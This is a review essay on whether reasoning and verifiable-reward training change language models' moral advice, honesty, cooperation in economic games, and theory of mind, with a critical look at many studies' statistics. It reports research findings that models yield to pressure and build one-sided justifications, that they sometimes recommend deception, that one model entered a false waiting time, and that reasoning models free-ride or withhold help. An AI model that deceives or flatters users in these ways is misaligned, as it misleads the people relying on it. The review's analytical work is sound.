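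The wording of the prompts might explain the disagreement. The subject of the questions does not, because reasoning also made the models in the first study yield more on factual questions. In Kim and Flanigan's strongest note, "leading experts" declared one option the only correct answer, and the model was allowed a sentence or two of reasoning. In Feng and colleagues' study, a professor merely suggested an answer that "may be correct", and the model could work through the problem step by step.

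The average in the first study also depends heavily on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Across all nine models, harmful yielding on moral questions rose from 37% to 51% with brief reasoning. Without Llama-3.2-1B, it rose only from about 40% to 46%.

Kim and Flanigan's main claim is that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. On factual questions, models followed notes that pointed to the right answer more often than they followed misleading ones, but on moral questions they followed both about equally. However, the models' original moral answers matched the answer key only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If the key is so weakly related to a model's own judgments, the model has little basis for distinguishing "helpful" notes from "misleading" ones, and we should expect it to follow both equally. The increase in yielding is therefore more informative than the comparison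 between good and bad pressure.

Both studies also suggest that a model may defend a conclusion it took from someone else. Kim and Flanigan classified moral traces from cases where the model had given in to a claim about experts or the majority, and found that the claim had shaped the reasoning itself in 82% of them. Feng and colleagues found that when reasoning led a model towards the user's view on a question without a fixed answer, the trace tended to leave out considerations on the other side. If the friend hints that she wants to report her colleague, she could get a one-sided case for doing so. The model would look committed, although a hint in the other direction might have produced the opposite case.

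### The connection to RLVR

Confirmatory reflection is the best supported of the three meanings of growing commitment, though it has been counted directly only in mathematics. Confidence rises with longer reasoning in some experiments and falls in others. A general refusal to yield fits the evidence worst, since models often give in to pressure that contains no argument.

None of the studies shows that RLVR causes confirmatory reflection. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained to imitate reasoning traces. In two models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, better first answers added 7.7 points of accuracy to the smaller model and 4.6 to the larger one, while better reflections added only 0.1 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning therefore did little to make reflection more useful, but the comparison does not show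 that it made reflection more confirmatory. Both models had already been trained on reasoning traces, so their reflection could have become confirmatory during that earlier training.

RLVR is more clearly linked to overconfidence in general, a link Damani and colleagues found on factual questions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3-8B through GRPO training on mathematics, with thinking mode off. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and a measure of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

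However, this overconfidence grows over the course of training, and a model could still be equally overconfident throughout a trace. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of the reward, because the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But their proof shows only that this policy is one of the best, since a model that spread its probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward.

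Damani and colleagues come closer to linking RLVR with commitment inside a reasoning trace. They tried to measure a trained model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its final answer. This worked poorly because the model had usually committed to an answer while reasoning, which inflated the probability. But they did not test whether the same model was less committed before RLVR.

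Changing the reward reduced the overconfidence, as with the Brier score. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its reasoning and rewarded that statement separately from the answer. The calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with accuracy about as high as under ordinary GRPO. Their training signal was the share of a group's attempts that a program marked correct, which no program can calculate for the friend's question.

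## Moral choices with reasoning switched on and off

Flaws in a reasoning trace matter to the friend mainly if they change the advice she gets. Researchers have tested for such changes by comparing the moral choices models make with and without reasoning. To switch reasoning on or off, they change the prompt, the thinking mode or the model itself.

### Verdicts with thinking on and off

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) had five models judge 100 short scenarios with thinking off and on, changing only the thinking mode. The scenarios included trolley problems, questions of loyalty and fairness, and policy disputes such as predictive policing. For each, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose a label for the ethical framework behind it. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

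| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, at least 91% of verdicts stayed the same whether thinking was on or off. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because even within one mode, a model's three answers disagreed about the verdict on up to 7 scenarios and about the framework on 4 to 22. The framework changed more often than the verdict in every model, so thinking may affect the justification more than the conclusion. But there were six possible frameworks and only two possible verdicts, so the framework had more ways to change.

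Claude's average of 33 tokens is about 25 words, hardly enough to list three considerations. Its result therefore reveals almost nothing about long reasoning. Qwen thought for longest and changed the most verdicts, but Gemini thought about six times as long as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. (Gemini's "off" setting also allowed a little thinking.)

With reasoning switched off, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree in a four-to-one split and four in a three-to-two split. On the 21 scenarios where the models had not all agreed, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 when reasoning was switched on.

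If thinking had no effect, a difference this large would appear about 2.6% of the time. But Madur made around 20 comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 40%. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Another reason for doubt is that Madur chose the disputed scenarios because the models had disagreed on them with reasoning off. Random variation alone would therefore tend to produce more agreement when the models answered again with reasoning on. The models had all agreed on the other 79 scenarios, so agreement there could only fall, and it did on four.

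Even a real increase in agreement would not show better judgment. The disputed scenarios included harmless taboos and torture to find a ticking bomb, where thoughtful people disagree, so the models might have been converging on one answer to questions that have no single right answer. Madur wrote the scenarios and collected no human verdicts on them, so the study also can't show whether thinking brought the models' answers closer to people's.

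Inconsistency is easier to interpret. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as someone's nationality, religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict changed between versions in three scenarios without thinking and in one with it. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen the number fell from two to one, and for Claude and Gemini it stayed at one. Thinking therefore seems to have helped a little, though some of these details, such as a criminal record, could be morally relevant. When Madur reworded scenarios without changing the details, Claude and DeepSeek were each consistent on all ten pairs without thinking and on nine with it.

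### Reasoning and honesty

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent effect in *Think Before You Lie*, where they controlled reasoning mainly through the prompt. In their dilemmas, being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend an option either immediately or after writing 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of deliberation, or deliberation of any length. The main experiments used six Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models that had not been specially trained to write reasoning traces.

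When they had to answer immediately, the models recommended honesty about 80% of the time, and less often as the disadvantages of honesty grew. Deliberation made every model family significantly more likely to recommend honesty, although the share could rise by at most about 20 percentage points. Longer deliberation generally strengthened the effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model, also became more honest when it reasoned, but its thinking level made almost no difference. People seem to do the opposite, since earlier experiments found them more honest under time pressure.

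One possible explanation is that a model needs time to find good arguments for honesty. To test this, Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from Gemma 27B's traces and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were right for about 97% of the traces that led to an honest recommendation, but for only 53% of those that led to a deceptive one, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons, with little sign that a recommendation to deceive was coming.

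The researchers suggest instead that deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording a dilemma, sampling another answer or adding noise to the network's internal activity reversed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. On this account, honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's internal space, so a model that moves around that space while writing a long reasoning trace is more likely to end up at an honest answer.

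A simpler explanation is that models which usually prefer honesty recommend deception mainly in close cases, where almost any disturbance switches them back to honesty. However, Gemma 27B gave its recommendations a probability above 0.9 whichever option it chose, which counts against this explanation, although the probabilities were measured after it had reasoned. The prompt itself also caused part of the effect, since the instruction to deliberate was often enough to reverse an answer before the model had written anything.

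The balanced lists look like case enumeration on a moral question, yet the advice became more honest. Honesty was usually the better choice, and where it was, the habit of listing cases appeared without doing harm. But honesty wasn't obviously better in every case. In one dilemma, a pregnant woman fears that her conservative community will reject her, and the researchers count concealing the pregnancy as deception. A general shift towards honesty could produce bad advice for her. Giving good advice also doesn't guarantee good conduct. In the role of Dana, Olmo 3 often entered a false waiting time.

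### Closeness to human intuition

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, gives more support to the hypothesis. It compares quick, intuitive answers with explicit reasoning on taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI systems. Answers from models without reasoning were closer to human intuitions. Reasoning models more often decided by consequences or by a rule, sometimes compromising someone's autonomy or privacy.

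Deciding by consequences and deciding by rules often lead to opposite actions. For example, pushing one man off a footbridge to save five has better consequences but breaks a rule against killing. But both approaches settle a case with a single principle, which fits the habit of searching for one correct answer. Madur's models used one of these two frameworks for at least 75% of their answers, but thinking changed the shares by only a few points. Models may tend to use such principles even when they don't reason first.

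Human intuition is also a doubtful standard, especially for taboos. Psychologists have found that people condemn some disgusting acts, such as eating a pet that died in an accident, even when they can't identify anyone the act harms. A model that concludes such an act is acceptable because nobody was hurt departs from intuition, but many philosophers would agree with it. Overriding someone's privacy is harder to defend, yet a measure of distance from intuition counts both departures as errors.

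The study describes its comparison both as a change in the prompt and as a difference between kinds of model, so other differences in training could also explain the gap.

### The public goods game

Experiments on cooperation have produced much larger effects. Many use the public goods game, in which each player does best by keeping their money but the group does best if everyone contributes. In one version, four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them in a common pot. The pot doubles, and all four players share it equally. The table shows one player's final score.

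| Other players who contribute | Score if this player contributes | Score if this player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

A player always scores 50 more by keeping their 100 points, because a contribution of 100 doubles to 200 and the contributor gets back only a quarter of that, or 50. But if all four players keep their points, each finishes with 100 instead of the 200 they would have if everyone contributed. A player who keeps their points and still takes a share of the pot is called a free-rider.

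More generally, suppose $N$ players each start with $e$ points, player $i$ contributes $c_i$, and the pot grows by a factor of $\alpha$. Player $i$ then finishes with

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

Each point a player contributes is worth $\alpha$ to the group but only $\alpha/N$ to that player. The player's interest conflicts with the group's when $\alpha$ is between 1 and $N$.

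### Reasoning and free-riding

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave this four-player game to GPT-4o and at first varied only the prompt. With no reasoning steps, the model contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to reason in five or six steps, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and then answer again lowered cooperation by 57.7%. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, so the fall did not require reasoning training. In one example, the last of five steps was to protect the model's self-interest, although the game's instructions included no goal.

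The researchers then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and o1 in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, and its Thinking version twice. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 23 times, and R1 never did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they tested the same model with thinking off and on, and the number of contributions fell only from 99 to 93.

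Groups of four models also played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups contributed almost every time, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time. The GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so four models contributing in all ten rounds would add 4,000. Both averages closely match the gains implied by the contribution rates, so they are probably not separate evidence. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less in total.

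*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mostly compared different models. Seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Contributions grew by a factor of 1.6. A punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target. The researchers counted a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

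| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens.

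But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, which contradicts the claim in the paper's title. Only the o3-mini rows vary how much one model reasons, while the other rows compare models that differ in size, developer and training. The high-effort figures are weak evidence either way, because they come from a single run in which most contributions were large but nearly a third counted as free-riding.

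### Is free-riding a mistake?

Keeping the points is the correct answer if the aim is to score the most in a single round. Li and Shirado's instructions don't state this aim or suggest another. They describe a game with no named people, history or shared purpose, which looks much like an exam question whose textbook solution is to contribute nothing.

Some models do seem to apply textbook game theory. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, models whose cooperation collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely than cooperative ones to appeal to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. But Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini behaved much the same when the game was told as a story, so the dry wording can't be the whole explanation.

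Comparing the models with people also makes the free-riding look less like a defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites reviews of experiments in which people contributed an average of 37.7% of their money to public goods. The reasoning model o1 contributed 20%, about 18 points below that average, which is closer than GPT-4o's 96%, about 58 points above it. Ordinary models were closer to people only in the game with punishments, where people contributed nearly everything.

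Reasoning models still share more than a purely selfish player would. In the Dictator Game, such a player gives nothing, but o1 gave an average of 42 of its 100 points and R1 gave 28. Both gave less than the ordinary models they were paired with, which gave almost half.

The harmony game tests more directly whether a model understands the payoffs. It looks like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperation is the best choice for each player and for the pair. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, gave both games to three older models without reasoning and three newer reasoning models. In the harmony game, the older models cooperated about 60% of the time and the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore also have come from misunderstanding the game.

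The newer models were at least as cooperative overall as the older ones. Over 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 43% to 57% for the older models. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because the two generations also differ in size and training data. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones didn't in the main runs. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones at the harmony game, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from thinking during play.

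In other settings, models that reason strategically clearly misread the situation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies tasks in which a model loses nothing by helping another. Some models still withheld help and wrote about bargaining and leverage in their private notes, although sharing freely was the better strategy. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a different error in a game where two models must coordinate. With higher reasoning effort, models were more likely to invent a convention and assume their partner would follow it.

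The friend's question is closer to a game about punishment. If she reports her colleague, she might lose goodwill, while most of the benefit would go to the employer and to honest colleagues. Li and Shirado tested a simple version, in which a player sees one participant take points from another and can pay to penalise the taker. GPT-4o paid in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek's reasoning model paid in 100 and its ordinary model in 95. So reasoning doesn't consistently make models less willing to punish. A model would still misread the friend's question if it took her to be asking how to maximise her own payoff, because she asked what she should do.

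### Later tests of cooperation

Affonso's 2026 experiments covered 25 models and 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. That ranking of predictors is uncertain because Affonso lists the two least cooperative models, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, as models without thinking, although OpenAI built both as reasoning models.

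Closely matched pairs are more informative. The table combines Affonso's results with Li and Shirado's figures for the one-round public goods game.

| Comparison | What changed | Games | Cooperation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no steps → 15 steps | Prompt | Public goods, one round | 96 → 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking mode | Public goods, one round | 99 → 93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Thinking mode | Ten cooperation games | 39.8 → 39.3 |
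| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking mode | Ten cooperation games | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | Model | Public goods, one round | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Thinking | Model | Public goods, one round | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Model | Public goods, one round | 23 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Model | Ten cooperation games | 31.0 → 36.6 |

Turning on a thinking mode had little effect in any of the three models. In Affonso's study, the contrast between thinking on and off may be weaker than it looks, because models usually wrote a short explanation with their choice even when thinking was off. The result for the DeepSeek pair depended heavily on the games, since R1 cooperated less than V3 in one study and more in the other.

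What a model reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons, as it did when models interpreted "some". In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 model-game pairs, cooperation fell as the models saw more of the history. For example, gpt-oss-20b cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw the last two rounds and 21% when it saw the last 80. Changing the prompt to remove the written reasoning often made the fall smaller.

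But the models that kept cooperating also reasoned, and they wrote more about long-term consequences. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on traces of this kind from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including three that were not in the training data. They selected the traces for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% of the traces ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned mostly to cooperate.

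In these studies, reasoning made models more honest, sometimes more consistent and often less generous. The largest drops in cooperation were between different models rather than within one model when its reasoning was switched on, which might suggest that training matters more than the act of thinking. GPT-4o is the exception, because just prompting it to reason reduced its cooperation almost as much as replacing it with o1.

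None of these designs isolates training on mathematics. A better test would have the Olmo 3 base model and its mathematics-only version play both the public goods game and the harmony game. If the mathematics-only version contributed less in the public goods game but cooperated more in the harmony game, training on mathematics would have made it better at identifying which choice earns it more. If it cooperated less in both, the training would have taught it to defect even when cooperating earns it more.

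## Limited capability as an explanation

Models may give some bad advice because they aren't capable of giving better advice. A model might lose track of what a friend knows, what her colleague thinks she knows, and how their manager would react. If limited capability is the cause, such failures should become less common as models improve, regardless of how much mathematics they train on.

Poor moral and social judgment supports the limited-capability explanation only if the model lacks the necessary ability. A model that has the ability may still fail to use it because of bad habits or a shortage of suitable rewards.

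### How MoReBench scores moral reasoning

*MOREBENCH* contains 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 grading criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each set. In about 59% of the scenarios, the model advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked for them. In the rest, the model itself has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

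Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3. Positive weights mark points that a good answer includes, and negative weights mark things it should avoid. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judges which criteria a text meets. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the text handles correctly:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,h_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the text includes a desirable point or avoids an undesirable one, and 0 otherwise.

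Suppose the friend's question had only four criteria: the reply mentions that the colleague could lose her job (+3), asks how sure the friend is (+2), suggests a next step (+1) and recommends threatening the colleague (−3). A reply that mentions the job and recommends no threat, but does nothing else on the list, would score 6/9, or 67. A blank reply would score 33, because it would still earn three points for not recommending a threat.

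The criteria don't seem to favour particular verdicts. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios, and the two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average.

The main results cover the reasoning traces of 14 models on 500 of the scenarios. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the traces satisfied.

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest and highest model |
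|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1–69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1–71.0 |
| Integrating considerations logically | 47.9 | 26.9–65.1 |
| Helping the person decide | 50.1 | 27.0–71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0–85.5 |

Models scored lowest on integrating considerations, which means explaining how they bear on one another and making reasonable trade-offs. But the average was only about five points lower than for identifying considerations. The high score for avoiding harm may partly reflect how easy it is to satisfy a criterion by leaving something out, since even an empty response does that.

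Two Claude models met only 32% and 39% of the criteria for helping the person decide. Their traces often contained plans for a balanced analysis or a compromise but no concrete steps, which is the opposite of searching for one correct answer.

### Moral scores and mathematics scores

The researchers compared these scores with results on competition mathematics, programming, difficult questions from many fields, and users' preferences between chatbots. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that success in mathematics and code does not predict good moral reasoning.

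With only 14 models, however, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.53 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The observed value of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. All the models were also fairly strong, and a narrow range of ability can hide a relationship that would be clear across a wider range.

The traces were not strictly comparable. Open models provide their full traces, while developers of closed models usually release only summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for integrating considerations, although Gemini models are known for their results in mathematics and programming competitions. But when Zhu and Lazar scored the final replies of 13 models against the same philosophers' criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 75.1. Claude Sonnet 4, whose traces had been above average on four of the five kinds of criteria,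 came last with 63.4. Gemini's low trace score may therefore reflect its summaries more than its moral reasoning.

A true correlation near zero between mathematical skill and moral reasoning would fit with poor transfer from one to the other. It would not show that mathematics training harms moral reasoning, since such harm would probably make the correlation negative unless other improvements in the same models offset it. A correlation near zero would also be hard to reconcile with the simplest capability explanation, under which models that are better at everything else should be better at moral reasoning too.

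Results by model size are similarly hard to interpret. The smallest model scored highest in three of the five families with several sizes, and a middle-sized model scored highest in the other two. For example, gpt-oss-20b met 54.5% of the criteria for integrating considerations, compared with 47.0% for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion, so a small model could score higher just by writing more.

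They therefore calculated a second score that corrects for length:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s \times \frac{1000}{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the average length of a model's traces in characters. The largest model then had the highest score in four of the five families. This looks like support for the capability explanation, but the correction is severe. A model that scores 70 with traces of 5,000 characters drops to 14, while one that scores 40 with traces of 2,000 characters drops only to 20. If a trace makes its most important points early, writing twice as much cannot double its score, so the correction strongly favours brevity. The original score favours length, and neither ranking shows which model reasons better.

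In a further 150 scenarios, models had to reason within a particular ethical theory. The models met about 65% of the criteria for Kant's theory of duty and for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall happiness, but 58% for Aristotle's ethics of character. The researchers suggest that academic writing may cover the first two theories more, or that training on human preferences may favour them. Either explanation would attribute the gap to training rather than to a general inability to weigh considerations.

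### Are the criteria too demanding?

Zhu and Lazar argue that the low scores mostly reflect how the benchmark measures moral reasoning. They base this partly on the gap between the considerations that models can list and those they include in a reply. The gap was widest for the four small models, whose replies scored only 54% to 58%. These models therefore seem to know most of the relevant considerations but to be worse than the leading models at working them into an answer.

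Model size alone does not explain that weakness. On a larger set of the same dilemmas, the more recent Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72.4 for its replies and Gemma 3 4B scored 69.7, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.4, which scored 70.2. Improvements in training may have mattered more for these scores than extra parameters.

Zhu and Lazar also compared how philosophers and models worded their criteria. Across 5,181 pairs of criteria that made the same or a closely related point, the same replies met 89.4% of the models' versions and 81.4% of the philosophers'. The philosophers had often added requirements, such as that a solution be both suitable and humane.

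Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. They changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of the 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

This weakens the evidence that models reason badly about morals, but isn't strong evidence that they reason well. Scores rise when criteria become easier to meet, and a demanding criterion can be fair. For example, "considers the effects on the colleague" is more general than "mentions that she could lose her job over a small sum", but the specific point would probably help the friend more. Both models that rewrote the criteria were also among those tested.

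After the changes, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Perhaps a model with four billion parameters is that good at moral reasoning, but the revised test may be too easy to separate the two models. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method cannot check whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it. Nobody had given people the same task, so a score of 60% could be better or worse than a typical person's.

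### Training small models to track beliefs

Questions about theory of mind often have an answer key, so researchers can use RLVR to train models on them directly. If small models still can't learn the skill, limited capability becomes a more plausible explanation.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO on 3,200 questions, with rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the models on the correct answers without reasoning traces. The table shows accuracy on questions with four nested beliefs. Training questions had at most three.

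| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

After this training, the smallest model beat DeepSeek-V3, which scored 58.7% without it. Either model size was not what limited performance, or a model can answer these questions without tracking anyone's beliefs. Lu and colleagues favour the second interpretation because models fine-tuned only on answers did about as well as those trained to reason.

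The reasoning traces also differed greatly by model size. After GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 88% less and often just repeated its answer or copied the prompt's structure. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The 7-billion-parameter long-context model still wrote traces about as long as before and explicitly tracked who had seen what.

To test whether the traces contained useful reasoning, the researchers removed the conclusions and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3% with traces from the long-context model, and to 55.8% with traces from the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's reasoning was therefore worse but still useful. A judge model also rated this reasoning higher after training than before, even though the traces were shorter.

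This training did not improve or harm performance on school mathematics. That is weak evidence that rewarding correct answers in one subject can leave performance in another unchanged, though the hypothesis concerns transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics and code to moral and social judgment.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, looked for shortcuts in a similar experiment. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on seven combinations of three sets of questions. One result from HiToM, the set with deeply nested beliefs, was suspicious:

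| Number of nested beliefs | Accuracy before training | After training on one to three nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 48.3 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 34.2 | 94.2 |

A model that had learned to track beliefs should find questions with four nested beliefs harder than questions with one. This model found them easier, which suggests that it had learned a pattern in the computer-generated stories. When another copy was trained only on four-belief questions, its score on single-belief questions fell from 65.8% to 35.0%.

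The gains also disappeared on new material. On OpenToM, a set of stories none of the models had trained on, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model when it reasoned step by step. After training, one model correctly answered more than 90% of one dataset's questions about false beliefs in conversations, but it was no better than the original at listing which characters knew a fact from the same conversations.

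The capability explanation predicts that gains will fade on new cases, but a capable model's gains could also fade if the training questions let it learn a shortcut. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested this with four sets of questions that the researchers had checked for shortcuts. Reinforcement learning with reasoning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to unfamiliar subjects and more deeply nested beliefs. It also beat reinforcement learning without reasoning by an average of 7%. The earlier failure to generalise may therefore have come at least partly from the data.

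This result also limits how broadly the hypothesis can apply. Rewarding checkable answers can improve social reasoning, and writing out the reasoning can help, as long as the questions are about people and have no easy shortcut.

### Recognising a belief and using it

Good advice depends on predicting what someone will do as well as identifying what they believe. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether models could use a person's belief to predict their behaviour. In the earlier example, Tom moves Maya's lunch while she is at a meeting. A model that fails at this would correctly identify that Maya doesn't know about the move, but then predict that she will look in the new place.

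On one set of simple stories, Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score this far below chance points to a systematic mistake, perhaps predicting that characters will act on facts only the reader knows.

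Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Adding a brief round of training on an answered question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%. Much of the failure could therefore be corrected without a larger model. Putting answered examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy in judging whether the behaviour made sense from 26.2% to 14.0%.

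Performance was harder to improve on stories in which mental states change over time, where the best method raised Llama's score only from 19.7% to 32.6%. Saxena and colleagues caution that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had the necessary knowledge, and a remaining error doesn't prove that it lacks the capacity.

Another way to help is training the model to connect beliefs with actions. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to write short if-then rules linking what a character perceives to what the character will do. This worked better than prompting, supervised fine-tuning or ordinary reasoning. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters also improved GPT-4o-mini's answers, so size may still affect how useful a model's rules are.

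A study of planning more clearly supports the idea that the limit is specifically social. *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025) found that people did 11% better than OpenAI's o1-preview when a task required them to work out what someone else wanted. When the task supplied that person's preferences, o1-preview did better than people. It could evidently plan well but was worse at finding out what it needed to know about the other person. In the friend's case, the equivalent failure would be drafting a careful plan for reporting her colleague without asking whether she wants to report her. But the model dates from 2024, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

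### What reasoning adds

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* argues that reasoning training mainly helps models use their existing social skills more reliably. If limited capability were the main problem, the training might instead help by giving them new skills. The researchers gave psychological tests to several reasoning models and compared a version of Claude with its thinking on and off.

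Claude answered every question about classic false-belief stories correctly, with or without thinking. On longer stories with many nested mental states, it scored 100% with thinking and about 92% without. The difference was larger on 14 questions about altered stories, which were designed to mislead a model that recognises a familiar test and gives the familiar answer. With thinking, Claude got full marks on ten of these questions. Without thinking, it earned 70% of the available marks on the same ten. It earned no marks on the other four in either mode.

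One of Claude's mistakes suggests that it already had the ability to answer correctly. In the story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "Nike shoes". Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked only why, Claude corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box.

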